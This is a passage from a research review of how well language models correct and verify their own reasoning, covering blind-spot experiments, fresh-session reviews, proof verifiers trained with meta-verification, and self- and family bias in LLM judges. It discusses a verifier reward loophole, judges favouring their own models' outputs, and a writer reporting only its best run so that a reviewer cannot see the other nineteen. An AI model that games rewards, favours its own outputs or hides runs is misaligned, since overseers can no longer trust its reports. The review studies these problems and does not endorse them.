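Separating the steps is still useful, because it shows that detection and correction can come apart. Claude 3 Haiku corrected far more errors than it detected, presumably because it solved the problem again and got a different result. For the two weaker models, naming the faulty step first made correction less likely, perhaps because they often named the wrong step. (The paper's abstract says that this hurt all three models, but DeepSeek went from five corrections to eight.)

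The models reviewed only wrong solutions, so the detection rates do not show how often they would also reject right ones. A model that called every solution wrong would detect 100% of its errors. The correction rates likewise leave out any right answers that the models would spoil. DeepSeek repaired five answers, so it would gain overall only if it spoiled fewer than five of its 470 right ones. When the models could try up to three times, GPT-3.5's correction rate rose to 67.9%, but that figure is the highest rate in any round, and identifying the best round requires the answer key.

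### Where the claim of 2023 still holds

The claim that language models cannot self-correct reasoning is no longer true in general. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected most of its wrong SAT answers without making any right answer wrong, and better instructions can't explain why it kept the right ones. The claim was always weakest for tasks like this, where checking an answer takes only routine, careful work.

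The claim that models struggle to correct their own answers without outside feedback holds up better where checking an answer takes the same knowledge or insight as finding it. Newer models seem less likely than GPT-3.5 to change right answers to wrong ones, but this may be only because they change fewer answers. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), one round of self-review moved Qwen3-8B's average score from 50.0 to 50.1. On one of the tests, the model kept 95% of its answers. A vote over 64 attempts reached 52.2 but took much more compute.

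We don't yet know whether revision beats fresh attempts for the strongest current models, because the comparisons at equal compute used smaller or older models and gave conflicting results. For a research report, the SAT result suggests using self-review for checks that need no new insight, such as whether the percentages in a table match the counts. Deciding whether the training method caused the improvement is closer to the BBEH questions on which Claude Haiku 4.5 made as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right.

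## Experiments that show a model the same error as its own and as someone else's

A model may fail to correct its own wrong answer because it lacks the necessary knowledge or because it doesn't check the answer. An experimenter can distinguish these causes by changing only whether the same error appears in a user's message or in the model's own reply. If the model corrects "1 + 1 = 3" in the user's message but not in its own reply, it has the knowledge to correct the error but didn't check its answer.

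Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, a paper since revised, ran this test on 14 open models, none of them working as reasoning models. In one condition the user's message contained both the question and a wrong answer, and the model replied. In the other, Tsui wrote the same wrong answer as the start of the model's own reply and let the model continue. "Own" therefore refers to the place of the error, since the model hadn't made it. There were three datasets:

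- SCLI5 has 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, such as which letter comes after A.
- GSM8K-SC has 1,313 solutions to grade-school math problems, each with a mistake that GPT-4.1 planted.
- PRM800K-SC has 448 solutions to harder math problems, with mistakes that language models really made.

The measure is the share of corrections that a model loses when the error moves into its own turn:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn / accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

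On GSM8K-SC, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 97.4% of the time when the error was in the user's turn and 65.5% when the error was in its own, a blind spot of 33% (1 − 65.5/97.4). On PRM800K-SC, the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 38.2% to 8.0%, a blind spot of 79%. Both models lost between 30 and 32 points, but Haiku's blind spot is larger because its accuracy on user errors was much lower.

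The 14 open models had an average blind spot of 64.5%. Their average accuracies were:

| Dataset | Error in user's turn | Error in model's turn | Model's turn, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. The word gives no mathematical information, so the models must already have had the knowledge needed to correct the error. But every item contains an error, so the test doesn't measure how many correct answers the word would cause models to change to wrong ones in ordinary use.

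Part of the effect may have little to do with authorship. "The answer is 3." looks like a finished reply, and a model that has finished replying usually stops. When the same sentence is in the user's message, the model has to write something. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the speaker's role from that of the error's position. Neither version of the SCLI5 prompt asked the model to check anything, so the blind spot mainly measures whether models correct errors unprompted.

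Training seems to explain much of the blind spot. In five common sets of training conversations, the median example contained no words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". In one set of traces from reasoning models, the median was 170. When Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples containing corrections, its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. On GSM8K-SC, its accuracy on errors in its own turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, while its accuracy on the user's errors fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. That fall also shrinks the blind spot, so the 76.0% somewhat overstates the improvement.

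Tsui also computed the average difference in Llama's internal activity between the two conditions, then subtracted a multiple of it from that activity while the model processed an error in its own turn. Accuracy on GSM8K-SC rose from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random change of the same size left it at 1.9%. This is good evidence that the model's representation of whose turn it is affects correction, at least in small models.

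### Errors that the models made themselves

The 64.5% comes from errors that the model had not made itself, but that were inserted into its response. Tsui also tested errors that three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had made naturally and left uncorrected. When these errors were presented as the user's, the models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the dataset, or about 74 of 988 errors overall.

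When the errors were in the user's turn, Qwen2.5-7B corrected 89.5% of the planted errors in GSM8K-SC and 57.6% of other models' errors in PRM800K-SC. It corrected only 6.4% of its own errors from another math benchmark. Difficulty explains some of the gap, since that benchmark includes olympiad problems, but the figure was still only 12.5% without the two hardest sets of problems.

An error that a model missed when checking its own work is more likely than a planted error to come from a gap in the model's knowledge. Presenting the error as someone else's can prompt the model to check again, but it can't supply the missing knowledge.

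Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the errors the models had the knowledge to catch. The scoring also required a correct final answer, so a model that noticed the error but couldn't fix it counted as failing. A reviewer that only has to reject wrong work might do better. But some of the corrections might have happened if the model had simply answered the question again.

A fresh session makes the same change as this experiment, because it moves the work out of the model's own turn. If a model starts at 70% accuracy and corrects 7.5% of its wrong answers this way, it can spoil at most 3.2% of its right ones and still break even. The 64.5% figure alone would lead a reader to expect much more from a fresh session.

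Stronger models can do far better on some natural errors. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer, such as whether a number is prime. The models usually answered in the first word and then made up a justification. GPT-4 said that 9,677 is not prime, falsely claiming that it equals 13 × 745, but when asked separately, it correctly answered that 13 isn't a factor. In new sessions, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own false claims as false, and GPT-4 identified 87%.

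These errors came from answering before reasoning, so the models often had the knowledge to avoid them. The models also didn't have to find the false claim, because the experimenters asked about it alone. The experimenters tested only false claims, so the rates don't show how often the models would have rejected true ones.

A model often fails to catch its own wrong answer even in a fresh session. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models check answers to questions about medical images in a fresh context, without telling them which model wrote each answer. Even after adjustment for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, all six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models', with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times higher. A judge that accepts 40% of other models' wrong answers would accept 61% of its own at the low end of that range and 85% at the high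 end.

This could be favoritism, or the model could be repeating its mistake, since a model that misreads an X-ray when answering will probably misread it again when checking. Some models' errors are also harder for any model to spot. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which uses difficult math problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching errors in its own solutions, but GPT-5 was also worst at catching errors in Gemini's.

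### Naming an error and reaching the right answer

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a false statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and explicitly asked the model to audit its work. In other conditions, they also repeated the statement verbatim in a user's message, a calculator's response or a block labeled as memory. They tested nine models in 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems in each.

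In 10 of the 12 combinations, at least one outside source made the model significantly more likely to say that the statement was wrong, by 23 to 93 percentage points in the best condition. Repetition alone doesn't explain this. Qwen2.5-72B named the error 17% of the time without repetition, 23% when the experimenters repeated the statement within its own reasoning, and 70% when they put the copy in the memory block.

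Final answers changed much less:

| Model, math problems | Location of the false statement | Named the error | Right final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Own reasoning only | 16.7% | 76.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Also in memory block | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Own reasoning only | 0.0% | 70.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Also in memory block | 86.7% | 56.7% |

None of the differences in final answers was statistically significant, although 30 problems are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Llama apparently recalculated the result and carried on without mentioning the mistake. That is good enough for someone who only needs the answer, but when a model does this in a review, its report omits the error and the flawed step stays in the work.

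The sample includes only problems on which the model had already failed to name the error unprompted, so the gains would be smaller on a typical set. In a separate test on math problems that Qwen2.5-72B could solve, the model adopted a planted false statement in its final answer 83% of the time when the statement was in its own reasoning and at most 3.3% of the time when it came from outside. That difference is hard to reconcile with the small changes in the table, so the effect on final answers remains uncertain.

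### Accepting a correction to one's own draft

A model might also resist corrections because the draft is its own. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested this on IFEval, whose instructions a program can check. They collected drafts that broke an instruction, then used the program to find one small edit to each draft that fixed the problem without breaking another instruction. The model that had written the draft decided, in the same conversation, whether to accept the edit. A model from another family made the same decision in a new conversation. Neither model was told that a program had approved the edit.

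Over 85 drafts, the models that wrote them rejected 15.3% of the good edits, and fresh models rejected 20.4%. The difference of −5.1 points has a 95% interval from −12.9 to +2.7, so the experiment found no sign of models defending their own work. Guey and Bougault say they can't exclude effects smaller than about 13 points.

The comparison has a serious confound, because the fresh reviewer is always a different model and some models are stricter than others:

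| Author | Drafts | Rejected by author | Rejected by fresh models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 34 | 13.7% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 19 | 17.5% | 15.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19 | 15.8% | 29.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 | 15.4% | 43.6% |

The authoring models' rates are nearly the same, while the fresh models' rates differ fivefold. If authorship raises a model's rejection rate for good edits by 8 percentage points, but the fresh model is 13 points stricter to begin with, the experiment would show a difference of −5 points and hide the bias. The interval covers only sampling error, so it doesn't limit how large a hidden bias could be. Asking the author's model again in a fresh session would remove this problem.

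An earlier pilot did hold the reviewer fixed. Two models saw the same draft described either as their own or as another model's, and they accepted 44.3% and 43.5% of the good edits. But the pilot used only 11 drafts, and some of the labels were false.

Even a clean version of this result would be little evidence about how well models find errors, because every edit in the main test was good and a model that accepted everything would have had a perfect score. The task also differs from rating one's own work, a setting in which *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models are more lenient toward actions presented as their own.

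### Reviews in the same session and in a fresh one

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared review sessions that all used the same model. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 10 pieces of code, 10 technical tutorials and 10 presentation scripts in Korean, and planted five errors in each. It then reviewed each item three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 360 reviews. Precision is the share of reported problems that match a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors found. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), calculated for each review and then averaged.

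| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, work and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

A review in a fresh session did clearly better than a second review in the same session (p = 0.004). It also scored 1.5 points higher than a single review in the same session, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26), and the single review found slightly more of the errors.

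The first version of the paper claimed a clear advantage over both. Song later found that 92% of the descriptions of problems in one same-session run appeared word for word in the script that created the result files. Song excluded the run because it was impossible to confirm that the model had written them. With that run included, the advantage over a single same-session review would still be significant. The fresh session's F1 was 37.2% in its first run but 25.0% and 23.7% in the other two.

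The conditions also differed in language, with fresh-session reviews mostly in English and same-session reviews in Korean. English may have helped the model reason, but the program that matched findings to errors compared keywords with Korean text and may have missed some findings written in English. It is unknown which condition the language difference favored overall.

A follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), compared which problems the reviews found. The overlap, which is the number of problems both reviews found divided by the number either found, averaged 59.9% between a fresh and a same-session review, and 52.2% between two fresh reviews. Fresh reviews therefore differed more from each other than from same-session reviews, the opposite of what would be expected if a fresh session removed a particular blind spot. The best fresh review found 56 of the 150 planted errors,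 and the best pair of fresh reviews together found 64.

Reviews in a fresh session missed nearly three quarters of the errors on average, even though planted errors like these should favor a fresh session if the problem is that models don't check their own turn.

### When a fresh session helps

The results conflict less when we consider what the model had to do. The largest effects appear when nothing prompts the model to check its work, as in Tsui's experiment, or when it has to name the mistake. A model asked to review its work is already looking for errors, so moving the work to a new session changes less. When the experimenter also supplies the correction, as Guey and Bougault did, the model doesn't have to find anything.

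Failing to check is also a smaller problem in recent systems. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) found that ten command-line agents tried to verify 99.5% of their completed solutions. Many errors still remained, and the agents repaired only about half of those they detected.

The kind of error matters just as much. A fresh session can catch an error the model knows enough to recognize, such as a wrong sum or a hasty yes. It can also stop mistakes from spreading through a long conversation. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that copied a setting from its earlier code into new code, where it caused a bug. When the earlier reply was removed, the model wrote the new code correctly. But a reviewer in a fresh session still has to read the flawed work, and *Contextual Drag* (2026) found that a wrong draft can bias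 a model's new answer toward the same error even after the model has recognized the draft as wrong.

A fresh session needs new information to catch errors that come from missing knowledge. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains how a second copy of a model can get it, for example by looking up the source of one disputed claim or recalculating one number. The second copy has the same tools as the one that wrote the answer, but it can use them on a narrower question.

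A fresh session can also remove evidence. When a writer reports only the best of twenty versions, as in the example at the start, its own session contains all twenty runs, but a fresh reviewer that receives only the report cannot know about the other nineteen. A laboratory should therefore run the review in a new session, give the reviewer the experiment logs, and ask the reviewer how many versions the writer tried and which questions it used to choose among them.

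## Models trained or arranged to check their own reasoning

Reasoning models check their work as they go, and some now do very well on problems that require long proofs. The source of the checking partly determines whether they have overcome the self-correction failures seen in 2023.

### Checking learned in training and checking added by a prompt

Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program compares each answer with an answer key, and training makes the reasoning behind the right answers more likely. If rechecking a step leads to more right answers, the model learns to recheck. Rechecking still counts as intrinsic self-correction when the model does it without outside feedback during use, even though the model learned to do it from outside feedback during training.

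A prompt such as "find the errors in this solution" leaves the weights unchanged, so it can only draw on checking ability that the model already has. The 2023 experiments used such prompts on models with little training in checking long chains of reasoning. Many recent experiments combine prompting with this training by prompting reasoning models.

Anyone can also prompt a model to review a new kind of work, such as a research report, but training a model to check its answers on problems with answer keys may not help much when it reviews a report that has none.

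### What reasoning models do after their first answer

A reasoning model often reaches an answer, writes something like "let me verify", and continues for pages. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how much this later text contributes. They collected 3,427 reasoning traces from each of eight open models on five sets of competition math problems. They used another model, gpt-oss-120b, to identify the lines in each trace that gave a candidate answer. Human annotators checked 426 of these candidates and judged 94% to be correctly extracted.

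The experimenters counted everything after the first candidate answer as reflection and compared each candidate with the one before it. In over 90% of cases, the later candidate confirmed the earlier one, whether the earlier one was right or wrong. For most models, the answer changed from wrong to right in less than 2% of cases.

The effect on accuracy was correspondingly small:

| Model | MATH500, first → final answer | AIME 2025, first → final answer | Average of five tests |
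|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 95.2% → 98.4% | 85.8% → 86.2% | 89.1% → 90.6% |
| Magistral Small | 94.0% → 97.0% | 70.4% → 72.9% | 82.0% → 85.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 92.2% → 97.4% | 67.9% → 70.8% | 81.2% → 84.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 90.9% → 93.9% | 74.5% → 77.0% | 79.3% → 82.4% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 92.3% → 94.9% | 66.2% → 68.8% | 79.8% → 81.4% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 93.1% → 96.2% | 65.0% → 67.9% | 78.8% → 81.2% |
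| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 84.4% → 89.0% | 33.1% → 34.3% | 62.3% → 65.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 85.2% → 90.8% | 33.8% → 35.4% | 61.5% → 64.4% |

The 90% figure understates how useful reflection is. Most first answers were right, so confirming them was correct. Models also restate their answers often. Qwen3 8B gave about seven candidates per trace on MATH500, so a trace with one correction could easily also contain five confirmations.

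A better measure is the share of wrong first answers that the models repaired, after subtracting the right ones they spoiled. On MATH500, the easiest of the five tests, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 8B both removed about two thirds of their errors. On the much harder AIME 2025, DeepSeek-R1 removed 3% and Qwen3 8B 9%. So reflection seems to catch slips on easy problems but do little on hard ones. Some of the MATH500 repairs may not be real, though. If the extractor misreads 6% of candidates, those misreadings could account for much of the 5% to 8% of first answers that most of the stronger models appeared to get wrong.

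Kang and colleagues also tested the effect of reflection by stopping Qwen3 8B at its first candidate answer. The model used 30% fewer tokens, and its average accuracy fell by 3.8 points, close to the 3.5 points in the table. The two methods agree less well on individual benchmarks. Stopping early lowered accuracy by 3.0 points on MATH500, where the estimate from the traces was 5.2, and by 5.8 points on AIME 2025, where the estimate was 2.9.

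Training on reflection raised accuracy mainly by improving models' first answers, not their later corrections. The researchers fine-tuned two models on traces cut off after the first candidate answer, and others on traces cut off after the sixth. Accuracy was about 4 points higher with the longer traces, of which 3.75 came from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections. Reinforcement learning similarly raised a 32-billion-parameter model's first-answer accuracy by 4.6 points and the contribution of reflection by 0.3 points. Even training on traces selected for containing a successful correction didn't teach the models to correct more. After a wrong candidate, the next one was right only about 4% to 6% of the time, whatever the share of such traces in the training data.

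These results don't show that reasoning models rarely check their work, because the count begins at the first visible answer. The method credits any earlier checking, such as recalculating a step, to the first try. The model may also check some of its work internally without writing anything down. A written "let me verify" doesn't prove that the model ran a separate check, since the network may already have settled on the answer. Cutting the text shows whether the later words affect the result, but not what the network computed before them. Better first answers after training could therefore mean better problem solving, earlier checking, or both.

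### Training a model to grade its own proofs

Grading a model's answers against an answer key rewards right answers even when the reasoning is wrong, and many proofs have no final answer to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek therefore trained a model to judge proofs and then to judge its own proofs.

They began with a verifier, a judge that reads a problem and a proof, lists the flaws and gives a score. They collected 17,503 problems from a website for competition mathematics, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample. A complete proof got 1, a sound proof with small gaps 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. During reinforcement learning, the verifier's reward was

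1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

provided that it also kept to the required format.

This reward has a loophole. If a proof fails because it divides by zero, a verifier that misses the division but reports a nonexistent flaw and gives the proof a 0 still gets the full reward. To close the loophole, the experimenters trained a second judge, the meta-verifier, on experts' scores of the verifier's critiques. It checks whether the alleged flaws are real and whether they justify the score. The experimenters then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the meta-verifier produced those estimates, and the verifier had been trained to satisfy it. The accuracy of the proof scores stayed the same.

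Before any training in self-assessment, the generator tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues saw this when they asked it to write a proof and assess it in one response, but they don't report how often it happened. The same generator could improve a proof once it had the verifier's criticism, so its difficulty was in finding the flaws.

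The experimenters then made accurate self-assessment part of the generator's reward:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |self-score − proof score|) × quality of the self-critique

The proof score comes from the verifier and the quality score from meta-verification. A generator that writes a worthless proof and rates it perfect gets 0. If it rates the same proof 0 and explains the flaw properly, it gets 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment gets 1. The generator therefore gets a higher reward for reporting a flaw than for claiming the proof is correct, and the highest reward for fixing the flaw before answering.

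For the hardest problems, the final model both wrote and checked the proofs. It started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 critiques of each. It then kept the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight critiques and wrote a new version for every pair. It repeated this process for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks.

False complaints matter more when a proof must pass 64 checks. If the checks are independent and the verifier wrongly rejects a sound proof 5% of the time, the proof has about a 4% chance (0.95⁶⁴) of passing them all. A flaw that the verifier misses 95% of the time has the same chance of surviving. But a flaw that the verifier can never detect always survives, and a search through thousands of proofs gives such flaws many chances to appear.

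Experts graded the final proofs. The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for high-school students, and four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human scored 90. Across the three contests, its proofs for all 20 fully solved problems passed the 64 checks. On the other four problems, the model typically identified the real flaws in its proofs, but this is a small sample.

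The problems were public before DeepSeek released the model, so the model may have seen solutions in training. The results also don't show how much of the benefit came from self-checking and how much from writing so many proofs. Some way to choose among the proofs was still essential, because a majority vote doesn't work for proofs.

### A loop of prompts on Olympiad problems

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, did no training of their own. They took Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5 as they were and gave each model several roles under different prompts:

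1. The model writes a solution, under instructions to be rigorous and to admit if the solution is incomplete.
2. It reviews and improves the solution.
3. Under a grader's prompt, it checks every step without fixing anything. It reports critical errors, which break the argument, and justification gaps, where a step may be true but lacks support.
4. It can review the report and remove false complaints.
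5. It revises the solution, and the checking starts again.

The procedure accepts a solution only if it passes five checks, and gives up if serious problems persist. Five checks are a weaker safeguard than 64. A flaw that the model misses half the time has a 3% chance of passing all five checks, but one that it misses 95% of the time has a 77% chance.

With each of the three models, the loop solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. Models scored lower on the same contest in *MathArena* (2025), which tests them on newly released competitions. There, each model wrote 32 solutions per problem and chose the best one for human graders. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%, Grok 4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%.

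The difference is too large to dismiss, but it is hard to interpret. Huang and Yang ran the whole procedure "some number of times" per problem and don't report how many. They also didn't measure how often the checker missed errors, although in their experience it seldom missed critical ones. And they offer the full proofs as evidence that the solutions are right, rather than scores from independent graders. If they discarded any wrong solutions that the loop had accepted, the success rate would overstate how much a user could trust an accepted proof.

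Some of the gain also came from additional reasoning tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per response, and its first attempt nearly always used them all. The second step let it continue unfinished work.

A later independent test answers some of these doubts. The MathArena team ran the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for university students, which took place after the code's release. Huang and Yang report that the loop scored 94.5%, enough for third place among 434 human contestants, while the model alone scored 57.7% and would have placed 92nd. The test still didn't give the loop and the model alone equal computation, so we can't tell how much of the 37-point gain came from the checks.

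The loop failed on the sixth IMO problem with all three models. Gemini's attempted proof relied on the claim that every tile in a grid lies entirely on one side of the uncovered squares, but a single tile can lie partly on both sides. None of the models reached a correct proof after more rounds.

### Tests on the models of 2026

Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that a model from the Chinese company RedNote scored 42 out of 42 at the July 2026 IMO. The best systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI had scored 35 a year earlier. RedNote says that the IMO's organizers received the solutions for grading and that no human intervened during the test, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). The result shows strong mathematical ability, but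 it doesn't show how much the model relied on checking its own drafts.

Zou, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared results with and without checking in *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction*. They gave 170 competition problems to four recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with the models' long reasoning mode switched off. All the correction methods below started from the same first answers.

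| Method | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | – | – | 42.2% |
| Self-Refine, prompts only | 17.3% | 4.5% | 50.3% |
| Step-by-step checks with computing tools | 38.7% | 1.7% | 63.8% |

Prompted self-correction helped all four models, unlike in 2023. They corrected wrong answers at 3.8 times the rate at which they spoiled right ones, and at 42% accuracy a ratio of 0.73 is enough to break even. At the same rates, a model that was already right 95% of the time would drop to about 92%. This matters because the same models would probably start with much higher accuracy with their reasoning mode on, which the experiment didn't test.

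The comparison with extra attempts is weak. A vote over three attempts scored only 39.6%, but the experimenters had set the models to always choose the most probable token, so the three attempts were unlikely to differ much.

The more successful method splits a solution into claims, checks them in order and stops at the first failure. It can check claims by running Python code, which counts as external feedback rather than intrinsic self-correction. Even so, the published counts imply that its first check accepted about 22% of the wrong answers, along with about 93% of the right ones.

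One of its failures shows how a check can repeat the writer's mistake even with a reliable tool. The problem asked for every remainder that a certain formula can leave on division by 32 when n is a positive whole number. Qwen3.6 35B first listed seven of the 16 remainders. The checker computed the formula for n from 1 to 50, and the model added four missing remainders. The checker then ran the same range again, found the same 11 remainders and approved the answer, although n = 51 gives a remainder that wasn't on the list.

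Models also still make errors that they can recognize. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, had 24 models write logical proofs in a simple formal language, so that a program could find the first real error. Models often used an invalid step in a proof but rejected the same step when shown it alone, and even the top models did this. A separate check could catch such errors because the model has the knowledge to recognize them, as in the experiments that moved an error out of the model's own turn.

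Better prompts can bring out more of that knowledge. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compares four open models and two frontier models as judges of human-graded competition proofs. The smaller open models were at most about 10% less accurate than the frontier models, but up to 25% less consistent when judging the same proof repeatedly. A set of prompts, each aimed at a particular weakness, raised their accuracy by up to 9.1%, and Qwen3.5 35B then matched Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models were not judging their own proofs, though. On research-level problems, *QED* (2026) reports that a model checking its own proofs in separate calls often missed subtle flaws.

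### Why proofs suit this kind of checking

The Olympiad results show that one model can write and check its own proofs and produce far more correct ones than it does unaided. But competition proofs have several advantages that other work may lack.

Experts largely agree on what makes a proof valid, and everything needed to check it is on the page. The grader in the Olympiad loop can therefore be prompted to check whether each step follows from the ones before. A report on a new training method, however, may be consistent in every line and still be wrong because it omits something, such as the failed runs.

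These systems also use a lot of computation on each problem. DeepSeek's model could read a proof 64 times and rewrite it for 16 rounds, which helps when the verifier detects a flaw on only some readings. Rereading takes little computation compared with research experiments, where resolving a doubt may require another training run.

The ability to check reasoning depends on training with known outcomes. DeepSeek had experts' scores for both proofs and critiques, and the companies behind Gemini and GPT-5 had trained those models on problems with checkable answers before Huang and Yang wrote their prompts. To train a comparable verifier for research reports, a laboratory would first need many reports whose conclusions someone had independently confirmed or refuted.

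DeepSeek relied less on experts as training went on. In the last two rounds, the verifier and meta-verifier labeled new proofs without human help, and Shao and colleagues found that the labels agreed well with expert judgment. The system labeled a proof "correct" if repeated checks found no genuine flaw. If the verifier consistently missed a type of flaw, proofs with that flaw would enter the training data as correct, and both the proof writer and the verifier would learn from them.

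## Comparisons of reviewers from the same family and from other families

If DeepSeek's verifier keeps missing one type of flaw, the company could have a different model check the proofs, either one from the same family or one from a rival company. Both could make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the proofs, and a model from the same family may also score them too highly.

### Extra credit for siblings

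Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human scores to separate favoritism toward siblings from real differences in quality. Nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama 3 and Mistral families answered 596 prompts, then scored all the answers on qualities such as completeness and correctness. Three trained annotators also scored each answer. The experimenters then fitted this regression:

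judge's score = judge's baseline + slope × human score + self-bias (own answers only) + family bias (siblings' answers only) + adjustment for the quality scored

The baseline accounts for how harsh or lenient a judge is, and the slope accounts for whether its scores respond more or less strongly to quality than people's do. Family bias is how much higher a judge scores an answer from another model in its own family than one from an unrelated model, when people rated the two answers equally.

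GPT and Claude judges favored other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The biases were small, but most average scores were between 0.90 and 1, so a bias of about 0.02 could change which of two leading models came first. The human scores are also imperfect, and a judge will appear biased if it gives a higher score for a real strength that the annotators overlooked.

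*Who Judges Matters* avoids relying on human scores by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. Judges from four open families compared answers to 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge saw its own answers. The measure is

family lift = support from the same-family judge − average support from the other three judges

where support is the share of comparisons that a family's answers win, with ties counting as half.

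| Family that wrote the answers | Support from same-family judge | Support from other judges | Lift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

All four families gave their own members extra support. Simply comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would misleadingly show a 16-point bias for Qwen and none for Yi, mainly because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's were the weakest.

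As with the medical rankings, the average lift of 6.7 points slightly overstates each judge's preference for its own family. Judges gave their own family 55.1% support on average, about 5 points above an even share. But the true preference could be larger. Judges reversed their choice in 55.4% of pairs when the answers swapped places, and counting each reversal as a tie hides any preference.

Familiarity may explain much of the extra support. Judges assigned a typical token a probability of about 50% in answers from other models in their own family, compared with 25% in answers from other families. After adjustment for quality, style and length, an answer's odds of winning were about 35% higher with a same-family judge (regression coefficient 0.299). When the experimenters also adjusted for the judge's likelihood advantage (how much more predictable one answer was to that judge than the other),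 the coefficient fell by 61% to 0.116, or about 12% higher odds.

That doesn't prove familiarity causes 61% of the bias, because shared training could make text from the same family both easier to predict and more appealing for some other reason. Quality seems a less likely explanation, since the family coefficient barely changed when the regression included human verdicts on which two annotators agreed.

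The bias doesn't always change how systems rank. *User as Code* (2026), which tests memory systems for personal assistants, checked a same-family Gemini judge by having Claude Opus 4.7 regrade every answer. Claude scored every system 2 to 6 points lower on one of the two benchmarks, but the ranking was stable on both.

### Extra credit for models trained on the judge's outputs

A judge can also favor a model from another company if that model (the student) learned from the judge's outputs. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls this bias preference leakage. It distinguishes three relationships between the judge and the model that wrote the student's training data: they are the same model, one descends from the other, or they belong to the same family.

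In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. The experimenters fine-tuned copies of a small base model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the fine-tuned models against each other.

The preference leakage score compares two judges, each the teacher of one student model. For each student, the score's formula takes the win rate from its own teacher, subtracts the average of the win rates from both judges, and divides by that average. The score is the mean of the two results. If each student wins 60% of the time with its own teacher as judge and 40% with the other judge, the score is (60 − 50)/50, or 20%.

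With GPT and Gemini models as judges and Mistral 7B as the student, the score depended on who wrote the training data:

| Writer of the student's training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A close sibling, such as GPT-4o when GPT-4 Turbo judges | 8.9% |
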